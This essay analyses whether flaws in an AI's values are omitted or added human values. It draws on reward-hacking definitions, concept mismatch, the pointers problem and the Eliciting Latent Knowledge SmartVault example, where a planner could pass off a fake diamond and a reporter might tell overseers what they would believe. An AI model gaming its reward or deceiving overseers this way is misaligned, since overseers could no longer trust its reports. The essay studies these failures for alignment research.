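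A simplification does not always exist. Theorem 3 gives the exact condition, which compares the variety of the available policies with the variety of the ties that the simplified function must keep. When there are many different ties, keeping them may force all the policies to tie. In the paper's example of an environment with two situations, two actions and four deterministic policies, any reward function that gives three of the policies the same value also gives it to the fourth, so a designer cannot freely choose which distinctions to leave out.

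In a later online summary of the paper, also called *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse doubts that these exceptions will do much in practice to save the idea of a pure omission, because they come from slightly changing a reward function so that it is almost the same on the finite set. The summary also shows that utilities cannot omit distinctions without reversing an order because they average over gambles. Functions in general can do so. For example, a function that turns every negative number into zero and leaves the others alone loses the distinctions between negative numbers but never reverses an order.

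A more serious objection is that one reversed preference may not matter. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats the proxy and true reward functions symmetrically. If some complicated policy has a low proxy reward and a high true reward, the pair of functions is hackable, but an agent that optimizes the proxy is unlikely to find that policy. They give the example of a dishwashing robot, which will probably not solve climate change while learning its job. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

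Later papers relax the definition or narrow the choice of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the original definition "particularly strict" and shows that a repaired proxy is unhackable when the only policies are a reference policy and the proxy's optimal policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if optimizing it yields less true reward than the base policy does. This definition is closer to what engineers worry about, but it measures the damage without distinguishing a proxy that omits something from one that adds something.

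We could also ignore reversals below a certain size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for agents that share a reward function but disagree about what their actions will lead to. One step of its argument also applies to utilities. If two utilities never differ by more than B, then no pair of options can be reversed by more than B on both scales. In the parcel example, doubling the AI's utilities and adding 0.5 changes none of its preferences and gives 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Each differs from the corresponding human utility (2, 1 and 0) by exactly 0.5, so no reversal is larger than 0.5 on both scales. The 25% gamble reaches that limit. But without the doubling, the AI's gain from the gamble is only 0.25, so the size of a reversal depends on how we match the two scales. Once we have matched them, swapping the agents leaves the size the same, so we can use a tolerance to identify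 a small fault but not to determine whether it is an omission or an addition.

### Agents with several separate concerns

All of these results assume that each agent's values fit into a single number, which may not be true of people. Someone may prefer a job with more pay and more free time, yet have no settled view about a job with more pay and less free time. Economists call such preferences incomplete, and many accept them. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote Robert Aumann's view that completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". They represent an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utilities. The agent finds one option at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every utility in the set.

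Pure omissions are possible for such agents, even over gambles. Suppose the owners of a forest value timber and wildlife but have no rate of exchange between them. They prefer one plan to another only if it is better in one respect and no worse in the other. Their AI values only timber. It never reverses their preferences, since a plan they prefer never yields less timber. It adds no values, since plans they consider equal yield the same timber. But it omits wildlife, since it treats plans with the same timber as equal even when the owners prefer the one that is better for wildlife.

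That omission may not be harmless, because the AI would still cut down every tree if that produced the most timber. The owners have no preference between a bare hillside with a great deal of timber and a living forest with less, so the AI does not reverse any preference of theirs, but it does decide a question they left open. This is different from an addition, even though the AI ranks plans that the owners do not, because having no preference is different from holding two plans equal. If the owners held the plans equal, one extra owl would make them prefer the plan that had it, whereas people who cannot compare two plans usually still cannot after so small a change.

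The same possibility appears in the theory of how a society should combine its members' preferences. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem implies that if everyone shares one utility, a planner who respects their preferences must have it too. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend the theorem to people with sets of utilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) points out that their rules let the planner hold a smaller set than the people do, even when all the people hold the same one. It treats this as a flaw and proposes an extra condition that makes the sets match. If the people stand for humanity and the planner for the AI, the smaller set is a pure omission. A more general theorem in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas's *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) helps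 to explain why this can happen. If a planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is, the planner's utility must be a linear function of theirs. Such a function can keep one of two numbers and ignore the other, but when there is only one number, it must either keep it or lose everything.

Incomplete preferences also help determine which utilities to list. McCarthy and colleagues (2021) prove that two sets of utilities represent the same preferences only if they generate the same *closed cone*, which is roughly all sums of those utilities with nonnegative weights, plus any constants. For the forest owners, timber and wildlife are the edges of this cone. Timber plus wildlife lies inside it, so adding that sum to the list changes nothing, while no correct list can include timber minus wildlife because it lies outside. The owners' preferences therefore determine the list of timber and wildlife,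 apart from the choice of units.

This works neatly only if the owners refuse every exchange. Suppose they are unsure of the rate, but sure that a unit of either good is worth between half a unit and two units of the other. They then prefer a plan if it raises both 2t + w and t + 2w, where t is timber and w is wildlife. A plan that loses one unit of timber and gains three of wildlife raises these sums by 1 and 5, so they want it. The AI that values only timber refuses, and the reversal is back. The edges of the cone are also now 2t + w and t + 2w. An AI that kept only the first of these would be guilty of a pure omission, but most people would say that it cared about both goods and valued timber too highly. (With only one acceptable rate the two edges merge, and we are back to a single utility.)

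### Lexical priorities

Some agents compare everything but give one concern absolute priority and use the second only to break ties, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match. These preferences violate the continuity axiom, which implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. In the parcel example, that gamble was the 50% chance of same-day delivery, which revealed the added value.

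In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) build on a theorem by Melvin Hausner. It shows that agents who satisfy every axiom of expected utility except continuity still have utilities, but these are lists of numbers, compared by the first entry and then by later entries to break ties. The paper applies this to an agent for which any extra chance of an unsafe outcome outweighs any amount of ordinary reward. In its example, the agent gives up a high reward on one side of a grid because the route is riskier, but goes for the reward when both directions are equally safe.

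Suppose humans put safety first and use reward only to break ties. An AI that cares only about safety then makes a pure omission, since it never reverses a human preference but is indifferent to how much reward it earns. If humans instead care only about safety and the AI uses reward to break ties, it makes a pure addition. This resembles an AI with a harmless hobby that it pursues only when nothing humans care about is at stake. Under the first set of human priorities, an AI that cares only about reward also adds nothing, because humans treat two options as equal only if both safety and reward match. But it reverses human preferences whenever more reward comes with more risk, so an omission without any additions can still be dangerous.

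Here too, preferences only partly settle the list. By Hausner's theorem, they determine the first priority apart from its unit and starting point, but the second only up to adding multiples of the first. If s is safety and r is reward, then r + 5s serves just as well as r for the second priority, because the second priority matters only when safety is equal. If the list is s and r, the AI that cares only about r has lost the concern for safety. If the list is s and r + 5s, the same AI wants the second item minus five times the first, so it seems to dislike safety.

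Few human values have this kind of priority. People drive across town for a good dinner even though the trip slightly raises their chance of dying, which they would never do if they put safety strictly first.

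## What happens when human and AI concepts do not match

Every definition so far has compared two rankings of the same outcomes. This works for parcels and coffee cups, because nobody disputes what the outcomes are, but an AI with different concepts may not recognize the same outcomes as a person. For example, a person would see two farms that differ only in how much the animals suffer as two outcomes, while the AI might treat them as one or divide them into several hundred.

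### Merging and splitting

A concept sorts situations into groups. An AI that monitors a hospital ward may group situations differently from the staff. Its concept is *coarser* than theirs if it merges some of their groups but splits none, and *finer* if it splits some but merges none. The two concepts *cross-cut* if the AI's concept does both, and are *one-to-one* if it does neither. A human concept can also have *no counterpart*, if no part of the AI's model, or combination of parts, serves the same function.

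| Relation | Human concept | AI's concept | Error the mismatch can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Fever | Temperature above 38 °C | None, so any error lies in the values |
| AI coarser | Asleep, unconscious | Lying still with eyes closed | Omission |
| AI finer | Asleep | Four stages of sleep | Addition |
| Cross-cutting | Suffering | Visible distress | Both at once |
| No counterpart | A soul at peace | None | Neither, until people decide what the concept stands for |

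An AI with the coarser concept cannot tell a sleeping patient from an unconscious one. If its goal depends on that concept alone, it must treat the two as equal, and the staff certainly do not, so the mismatch forces an omission. It cannot create a preference within a human category, because the AI groups together any two patients whom the staff group together. (The AI might still prefer sleeping patients to patients who are reading when humans value both equally, but an AI with perfectly human concepts could do that too.)

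An AI whose concept is finer than the human one does not have to make an error. It can give all four stages of sleep the same value, which makes its concept equivalent to the human one. But it could also add a value that humans lack, such as preferring patients to be in one stage of sleep rather than another when they are equally well rested.

The distinction between added and omitted values therefore remains usable when one concept is coarser or finer than the other. It does not depend on anyone's list of features, because merging and splitting concepts involve no weights. The result about gambles still holds, so an AI that acts on a coarse concept will also have some preferences between gambles that humans do not share. But the concepts themselves differ in only one direction, because the AI misses a distinction that humans draw and adds none of its own.

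Mismatches are worse when the concepts cut across each other. One patient on the ward groans in pain, and another is in equal pain but too weak to show it. A third weeps with relief at a good test result, and a fourth is calm. Suppose the AI wants as little visible distress as possible, so a drug that paralysed every patient's face would satisfy it completely. The AI is indifferent between the silent sufferer and the calm patient, which is an omission. It prefers the silent sufferer to the one who groans, although their pain is equal, which is an addition. It also prefers the silent sufferer to the patient weeping with relief, which is a reversal. If each concept sorts cases into two groups and all four combinations occur, such a reversal is unavoidable unless the human or the AI is indifferent between its own two groups. This AI has both lost a concern for suffering and gained an aversion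 to groans.

How two concepts relate also depends on the range of situations considered. On a ward where every patient in pain groans and nobody else shows distress, the human concept of pain and an AI's concept of visible distress pick out the same patients, so an AI trained there would seem to have the human concept. The concepts stop matching when a patient in pain is too weak to show distress.

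### Carrying a goal into a new model

Classifying the ward's concepts requires knowing all the patients and both ways of sorting them. An AI that has replaced its whole model of the world has no third description with which to compare the old model and the new one. De Blanc studies this case in a single agent whose goal is defined in its old model but whose new model makes better predictions. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. Its new quantum model may not refer to atoms at all.

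De Blanc's method translates each state of the new model into the old one and values it there. The translation φ gives probabilities, so a new state s can be partly one old state and partly another. The new utility is the average

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o)

over the old states o. To choose φ, de Blanc also builds a map in the other direction and asks each model to imitate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about what the agent's sensors will show. A computer search adjusts both maps to make the total disagreement as small as it can.

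In the worked example, the agent believes its corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, it can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matches the left and right ends with the old ones, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The middle square counts as the old second with probability 0.503 and the old third with probability 0.496. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is the desired result.

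A goal in the middle of the corridor is harder to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same map gives the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. If the designer meant "one step from the left wall", the agent now values the middle square, which nobody intended. But the designer may have meant the stretch from a quarter to a half of the way along. Half of the middle square lies in that stretch, so 0.5 is correct for it, and the second square's utility is too high. Both meanings pick out the same square in the four-square model, so the model alone can't determine which translation is faithful.

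De Blanc treats the failure as a goal that is no longer well defined, rather than as a loss or gain. Some loss does occur in the corridor, though. An old state translated into the new model and back usually returns as itself, but the new middle square, translated into the old model and back, does so only about 28% of the time. Colthurst (2013) raised a related objection. If the new model measures position more finely than the old one, the translated utility can become a step function, flat within each step and jumping suddenly between steps. The agent would then ignore differences that its new model can express. A reply to Colthurst points out that φ can shift its probabilities gradually from one old state to the next, which smooths out the jumps.

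### Diamonds without basic carbon

These problems can arise even when a goal has an exact physical definition. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, poses the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given a vast computer to run on. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers may still not know what carbon ultimately consists of, or they may know but be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model.

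In the entry's example, programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build an agent that considers only universes of classical atoms, with carbon as a basic ingredient. They tell it to increase the amount of diamond, measured by counting carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. In experiments, the agent then observes nuclear and quantum effects that none of its hypotheses describes directly. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is that a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and no one can predict what it would actually do.

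Arbital describes this mainly as a loss. An agent that gives no probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly as if it were indifferent to everything in them, so it has in effect stopped caring about almost everything it can affect. One could equally call this a gain, since the agent now works for diamonds in a place that does not exist, which its programmers never wanted. We would expect both descriptions to fit when the concepts cross-cut.

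The entry describes a desired step, *utility rebinding*, in which the agent decides that carbon "really" meant nuclei with six protons all along. In 2015 nobody had a formula for this. Even a good formula would have to settle cases that the old concept never raised. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and an agent whose concept had no place for neutrons has no view on whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Similarly, someone who thinks only in terms of whole persons may have no view about a chimpanzee, which has some of a person's mental capacities but not others. In these cases the finer concept raises a question about values rather than revealing an omission or an addition, and any rule for rebinding will answer that question, perhaps without anyone noticing.

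An unsigned comment below the entry calls the problem an artifact of the toy example. According to the comment, diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the goal directly into a fixed model, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real values. A system that had learned from experience what a word refers to could presumably keep learning after its understanding of physics changed. This is a fair criticism of the example, and developers do not write goals into language models atom by atom. But the entry's argument does not depend on discoveries in physics. According to the entry, an AI will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything about what they consist of. A learned goal can depend on the representation that changed.

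### Values that refer to things in a human's model

When human values are translated into an AI's concepts, the human concepts may also be the less reliable of the two. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, observes that people mostly value things they infer rather than sense, which statisticians call *latent variables*. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy, though they will never find out whether the friend is. A comforting but false report would not fulfil this wish, because the wish is about the friend. Yet "the friend's happiness" is a variable in that person's model of the world, and some variables in human models correspond to nothing real. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. What should a helpful AI do for this person if there are no ghosts?

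Wentworth argues that when human and AI concepts do not match, the AI can either use the human's model and predict the world badly, or use its own model, which does not contain the things people value. This problem does not always arise. Trees form a repeating pattern that even an alien could discover and use for prediction, so "tree" probably does refer to something. Research on natural latents tries to make this idea exact. For other concepts, we lack a definition of what it would mean for two variables in different models to correspond.

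On this account, too, the failure is fundamentally neither an omitted value nor an added one, because calling it either requires inputs to the human's values, and those inputs may not exist outside the human's model. One of Wentworth's examples does involve both, however. An AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and learns from how they rank them. People give lower rankings to worlds whose pictures include mass graves, but they miss killings that no picture shows. The AI concludes that people want to keep mass killings out of the news, so it learns a concern about news coverage instead of a concern for the victims.

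In a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*, Demski (2021) gives a harder version of the ghost example. Suppose that people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and then learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep all of these values, drop them all, or keep some and revise others. Their choice determines whether an AI's error is an omission or an addition. If people go on valuing honesty for its own sake, an AI that discarded it along with the ghosts has omitted a value, but if they stop, an AI that kept it has added one. Demski stresses that people might not trust their first reaction and would want help thinking it through, so even a perfect prediction of that reaction would not settle which values the AI should keep.

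The same essay considers an AI that is asked to get rid of depression but understands it as many interacting variables, with no single variable for depression itself. The AI should not aim to convince people that depression is gone, and it would do poor work if it fell back on their cruder model. Demski also doubts that it should just adopt the best available translation, since the best one may be bad. The alternative is to ask whether the people concerned believe that the AI's estimates track the truth about depression. A patient can believe that a psychiatrist judges depression better than the patient does, without sharing the psychiatrist's theory. This looks like the most workable standard in these papers, because it does not require the AI's concepts to match human ones one for one. But the AI's estimates are still judged against the human concept, which gives little guidance where it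 is confused.

### A diamond on camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats translation between AI and human concepts as a training problem. Its example is an imaginary system, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show after any series of actions, and the system picks a series whose forecast looks good to people. A series that swaps the diamond for a fake can look good too. The predictor must have represented the swap somewhere to forecast the video, so the designers train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

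People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those right. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator can find the point that contains the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault or in a robber's bag. The *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the forecast video. The two disagree only when the video would fool people, and those are the cases where the answer matters.

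Rewarding simpler reporters could favor the translator, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model stays the same size, while the translator may become more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from human ones. If the predictor is large enough, the simulator could be the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work in the worst case, so they count any consistent story in which a method fails as a reason to reject it, without claiming that the failure will happen.

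Their examples of mismatch fit the relations on the ward fairly well. An AI might use finer concepts than people do, thinking in atoms where people think in solid objects. It might also use concepts that look coarser, predicting society from principles that never mention individual people. They worry most about a "messy" mismatch that fits neither description, in which a person would not recognize the AI's internal computations as concepts at all.

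They describe the failure as neither a lost nor an added value, because the fault is in a report and the predictor need not have any goals. But if a planner then chooses actions based on those reports, its effective goal becomes a situation in which people would believe the diamond is there. Under this goal, unlike the intended one, a convincing fake counts as a full success and a real diamond behind a broken camera may count as a failure.

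### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Both this programme and de Blanc's method look for a correct translation. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an announcement about the same problem, explicitly states the assumption that the human's model and the AI's both reflect an underlying reality and that there is a way to map between them. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine denied that translation has a single right answer even between two human languages.

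The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. When a rabbit runs past, the speaker says "gavagai" and the linguist writes down "rabbit". A second linguist writes "undetached rabbit part", and every observation supports both translations, since wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. The linguists could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only if they already know which native phrase means "is the same as". If the phrase they use means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker will say yes whichever translation is right.

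This works the same way as a change of features. If you change what one term stands for and adjust the others to compensate, every complete sentence stays as true as it was. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, not just too little evidence to tell. Noam Chomsky objected that theories in physics also go beyond the evidence, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that even a complete physical theory would leave open which translation is correct. Philosophers still disagree about whether that answer works.

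A more practical reply is that behaviour and shared surroundings rule out most translations. Quine would have agreed with much of this. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (Raatikainen, 2005) shows that Quine never limited the linguist to yes-or-no answers. Blushing, stammering, running away and local customs also count as evidence. He said that "gavagai", as a complete remark about what is in view, translates "firmly enough" as "a rabbit", and that only the reference of the single term stays open. Even there, he thought linguists have good reason to choose "rabbit", because it makes conversation easier.

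The distinction between remarks and terms is useful for thinking about values. An AI's preference between two wards is like a complete remark, and people who share its surroundings can discover it by watching what the AI does. The features that the preference is "about" are like a single term. Observation can show that the AI prefers a silent sufferer to a groaning one, which is evidence against the claim that it simply minimizes suffering. But observation cannot show whether the assistant that neglects users' later good omits that good from its values or is impatient.

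Some translation problems, unlike Quine's, have a right answer. The direct translator and the human simulator agree throughout training but give opposite answers about a fake diamond, and one of those answers is false. Christiano and colleagues consider only such clear cases and set borderline ones aside. If an AI's concepts are strange enough, apparent rival translations may be rival predictions, in which case there is a fact to discover. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who want to know what a machine's terms refer to with Quine's linguist. The engineers have the advantage of being able to open the machine, but what they find inside may also need translating.

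### Concepts first, then values?

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems need to align the concepts they use to understand the world before they can attempt to align values. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), analyses what happens when a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour but ignores how that person sees the situation. For example, a woman might walk the long way round a park because she does not know about a gate. A system that assumes she knows about it may wrongly infer that she dislikes gates. The paper proposes inferring concepts and values together, and in its experiments people did something similar when they interpreted what others were doing.

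*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) goes further and calls the construction of alignable representations "the first task of AI alignment". It argues that training on human ratings works in particular settings because people and the system already represent the situation in similar enough ways. This fits the ward example, in which the ratings came from a place where all suffering was visible and so could never separate the two concepts. Requiring alignable representations is too strong if it means that an AI must have the same concepts as people. A finer set of concepts would be enough, as long as someone can rebuild the human concepts from it and the AI's goal respects them.

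*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes extending human language with new words rather than forcing the AI's concepts into existing ones. Some of the words would name human concepts that a machine should learn, and others would name machine concepts that people lack. In a first test, a language model learned one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. People already had the concepts of length and variety, so the test shows that a new word can steer a model, but not whether people could learn a word for something they have never noticed. If they could, the cross-cutting cases would become easier to describe, just as the ward is easier to describe with separate words for suffering and visible distress. People would still have to decide whether they care about what the new word names.

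## Whether human concerns can supply the list

The simplest defence of the distinction between added and omitted values is to insist on a human list:

1. When people ask what is wrong with an AI's values, they are asking about what matters to humans.
2. A list of human concerns is therefore the right list for describing the AI.
3. So an omission is anything on that list that the AI does not care about, and an addition is anything the AI cares about that is not on it.

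Step 1 is hard to reject. Yudkowsky argues for it in *Value is Fragile*, against readers who would happily leave the future to alien minds. These readers picture strange and wonderful civilizations, but they value strangeness and wonder themselves, and a paperclip maximizer has no reason to produce either. Anyone who wants to improve on human values needs a criterion of improvement, and Yudkowsky thinks we can find one only in human brains.

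Step 2 is more doubtful because it assumes that human concerns are already divided into separate items. "Later good" and "impatience" are both ordinary human ideas, yet they led to opposite conclusions about the approval-seeking assistant.

### Is boredom a value of its own?

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has every human value except boredom, which assumes that boredom is a single, separate value. Some critics deny that it is a basic value. Bored people look for something better to do, which leads them to find useful work, show others what they can do and make friends. If boredom matters only because it leads to these things, it does not belong on a list of things people value for their own sake. These critics also doubt that a mind without boredom could take over the world, since it would be bad at open-ended work.

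Others argue that if AIs had to compete in a changing world, those that never got bored might lose. Parrots, dogs and people get bored, while spiders and sea urchins apparently do not. The animals that get bored tend to have large brains and long lives, and to learn as their surroundings change. On this view, Yudkowsky's argument applies only to an AI without rivals.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to both objections. It describes a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake but cannot calculate the best recipe in advance. The AI might take a million years and use a whole galaxy to try every plausible recipe once, then eat the best one until the end of time. For the first million years, it would seem to love novelty. Competition rewards exploration, but an AI can explore by estimating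 the value of new information.

That shows how an AI could explore without being bored, but not how to count human values. The best argument for listing boredom as a separate value is that people find repetition unpleasant in itself, just as they can fear heights even behind a safe railing. Evolution presumably produced boredom because it was useful, but it produced friendship for the same reason, so having been useful to our ancestors doesn't disqualify a value.

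If boredom is an unpleasant signal in the brain, though, perhaps people only want the signal to stop, and a pill could do that. Most of us would still think that someone who took the pill and contentedly watched one film for ever had lost something. "Boredom" therefore seems to cover both a dislike of a feeling and a wish for a life that really does vary. *If Anyone Builds It* divides curiosity in a similar way, separating the impulse to investigate from the pleasure of finding out, and both from people's approval of that pleasure. That approval makes people warm to a raccoon fiddling with a container in the rubbish. A mind without boredom could have two omissions, one or none, depending on who draws up the list.

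### The feeling of discovery without the discovery

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that wants the feeling of discovery, whether or not the discovery is real. This mind is just as hard to classify. He describes it as missing one dimension of value, the idea that the things our feelings are about, outside the mind, matter. We could equally say that humans want to discover things and enjoy the thrill as a sign of success, while this mind has an added concern for the thrill itself.

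He is not sure that his converse case, real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, is possible, but he thinks that such a universe "might as well not be". Together the two cases suggest that humans value neither the feeling nor the discovery alone, but only the combination. If so, and if 1 marks an outcome that an agent wants, the preferences look like this:

| Outcome | Humans | Mind that wants the feeling | Mind that wants the discovery |
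|---|---|---|---|
| Real discovery, enjoyed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real discovery, not enjoyed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake discovery, enjoyed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mind that wants the feeling values real and fake discoveries equally if it enjoys them, which is an omission. It also prefers an enjoyable fake to nothing, although the humans in this example consider both worthless, which is an addition. We can reduce these to a single error by giving enjoyed real discoveries and enjoyed fake ones a row each. The mind then gives weight to both rows and humans only to the first, so its only error is an addition.

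The philosopher G. E. Moore used the term "organic unities" for wholes in which the worth of one part depends on the others. Ruth Chang gives the example of adding only pleasure to a life, which may not make the life better because the pleasure may then be out of balance with the rest. If human values often work like this, a list with one fixed weight for each ordinary concern cannot express them, and it makes little sense to ask whether an AI has lost "the" weight on pleasure.

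### One value or many

Philosophers disagree even about whether there is more than one basic value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), monists hold that there is only one ultimate value, while pluralists hold that there are several and that none reduces to the others or to a "supervalue". *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* describes pluralism as the dominant view today, though most philosophers long assumed monism.

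The choice of list affects the verdict on the mind without boredom. For a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, novelty is a means to pleasure, so a mind that replays the most pleasant possible experience has omitted nothing, provided the experience stays as pleasant. A pluralist who counts variety among the basic goods will say that the mind has omitted one value. A third philosopher might list well-being as the only value and say that it includes variety. The mind pursues something close to well-being in that sense but not identical to it, so it has omitted the only human value and added another. With a one-item list, any AI that wants something slightly different both omits a value and adds one.

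The encyclopedia warns that a single word may stand for several things. "Well-being" may be shorthand for pleasure, health, a sense of achievement and so on, and it seems unlikely that everything we call friendship is one thing. The encyclopedia still denies that the dispute is merely verbal, since some goods may really be unitary.

Regret could serve as a test for separate values, but it seems to separate too many. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose correctly. Nobody who takes £20 instead of £10 has anything to regret. But someone who rightly goes to a friend's wedding may still regret missing an expedition, which suggests that the expedition offered something different, not just less of what the wedding offered. A traveller who rightly chose Paris may also regret not seeing Rome, yet hardly anyone would put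 Paris and Rome on a list of basic values.

A philosopher can also be both a monist and a pluralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Value Pluralism* classifies James Griffin as a monist because he takes the fulfilment of informed desires to be the basic value. But he also thinks that people desire irreducibly different things, so from their own point of view there are many values. Someone could defend the human list at this second level, where nearly everyone agrees that many different things are valuable, but boredom was hard to count at that level.

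### What surveys can settle

Psychologists have tried to find the list by asking people. *ValueBench* (2024) collects 453 values from 44 established inventories. The predominant theory, proposed by Shalom Schwartz in 1992, has ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Curiosity comes under self-direction. Novelty comes under stimulation, together with excitement and challenge, so boredom is only part of one item on the best-known human list. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) considered separating novelty, excitement and challenge, but kept stimulation whole because people's answers about the three were so similar.

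Researchers often look for such lists with *factor analysis*, which treats the answers to many questions as the product of a few hidden factors. In symbols, x = As + n, where x stands for a person's answers, s for that person's factors, A for the weights that connect the two, and n for noise. The difficulty is that we can rotate the factors. If R is a rotation, then

(ARᵀ)(Rs) = As

so the factors Rs with the weights ARᵀ predict the same answers as the factors s with the weights A. Suppose that s₁ is a taste for novelty and s₂ a concern for other people. We could use (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 instead, which is the change from x and y to p and q in the earlier example, apart from the units. As *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains, if the factors are uncorrelated, equally spread and follow the bell curve, the rotated ones have exactly the same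 distribution. No amount of survey data can then favour one pair over the other. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) quotes an older verdict that most of the conditions used to settle the weights are "more or less arbitrary".

That conclusion is too broad, because the problem depends on the factors following a bell curve. If most people care moderately about both novelty and other people, but a few are passionate about one or the other, the passionate people form two streaks on a graph that show where the axes should go. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) shows that Varimax, a common rotation method, can find such axes if the factors are independent and do not follow a bell curve. But *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that the ambiguity returns if even two factors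 follow bell curves.

Schwartz's values are a poor candidate for the list, because he does not think they are independent. He arranges them in a circle in which neighbouring values blend into each other, and he wrote in 1992 that his way of dividing it "is arbitrary". The circle itself has good support. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) analysed questionnaire answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and recovered the predicted order of 19 narrower values exactly. But they also explain that researchers have divided the circle into anything from 2 to 19 values, and that several pairs of axes can describe it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found that the questionnaire consistently measured both 19 values and 4 broader ones in 9,590 Chinese participants, so even a successful test gives no reason to prefer either list. Comparisons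 between countries lead to a similar result. Kaasa and Minkov (2022), in *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?*, rotated the axes of one published model of culture until they lined up with those of others, and concluded that there is "no right or wrong placement of axes".

Some ways of dividing the circle of values are still more useful than others. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society were more likely to expect harm from immigration, but valuing their own safety did not predict this expectation. A researcher who studies attitudes to immigration should therefore treat societal and personal security as separate values. Schwartz and colleagues advise using as many values as the purpose requires.

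The number of values an AI omits depends on which list is used. An AI that gives no weight to other people or to nature omits one value on the list of four (self-transcendence), two on the list of ten (benevolence and universalism) and five on the list of nineteen. On a list with only growth and self-protection, it omits neither but gives too little weight to growth, which also includes values the AI may share, such as stimulation.

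Surveys of this kind are also least able to detect the concerns that humans share most completely, which an AI should not lack. This is because factor analysis relies on differences between people. If everyone were equally opposed to being tortured, their answers about torture would not vary, and the analysis would find no factor for it.

### Lists drawn from language models

Researchers also apply human lists of values to AI systems, sometimes with odd results. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used five language models to sort questions from the World Values Survey, a large international poll, under Schwartz's ten values. All five put a question about the importance of friends under both stimulation (excitement) and conformity (obedience). A person or model that rates friends as unimportant therefore scores lower on both values.

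The alternative is to start from what the models write. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. They had Claude models name the values in each response, which produced 3,307 distinct values, from "helpfulness" (in 23.4% of the conversations) to "filial piety". They grouped these into 266 clusters, then into 26, and finally into five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. The list has separate entries for personal, team, patient and learner autonomy.

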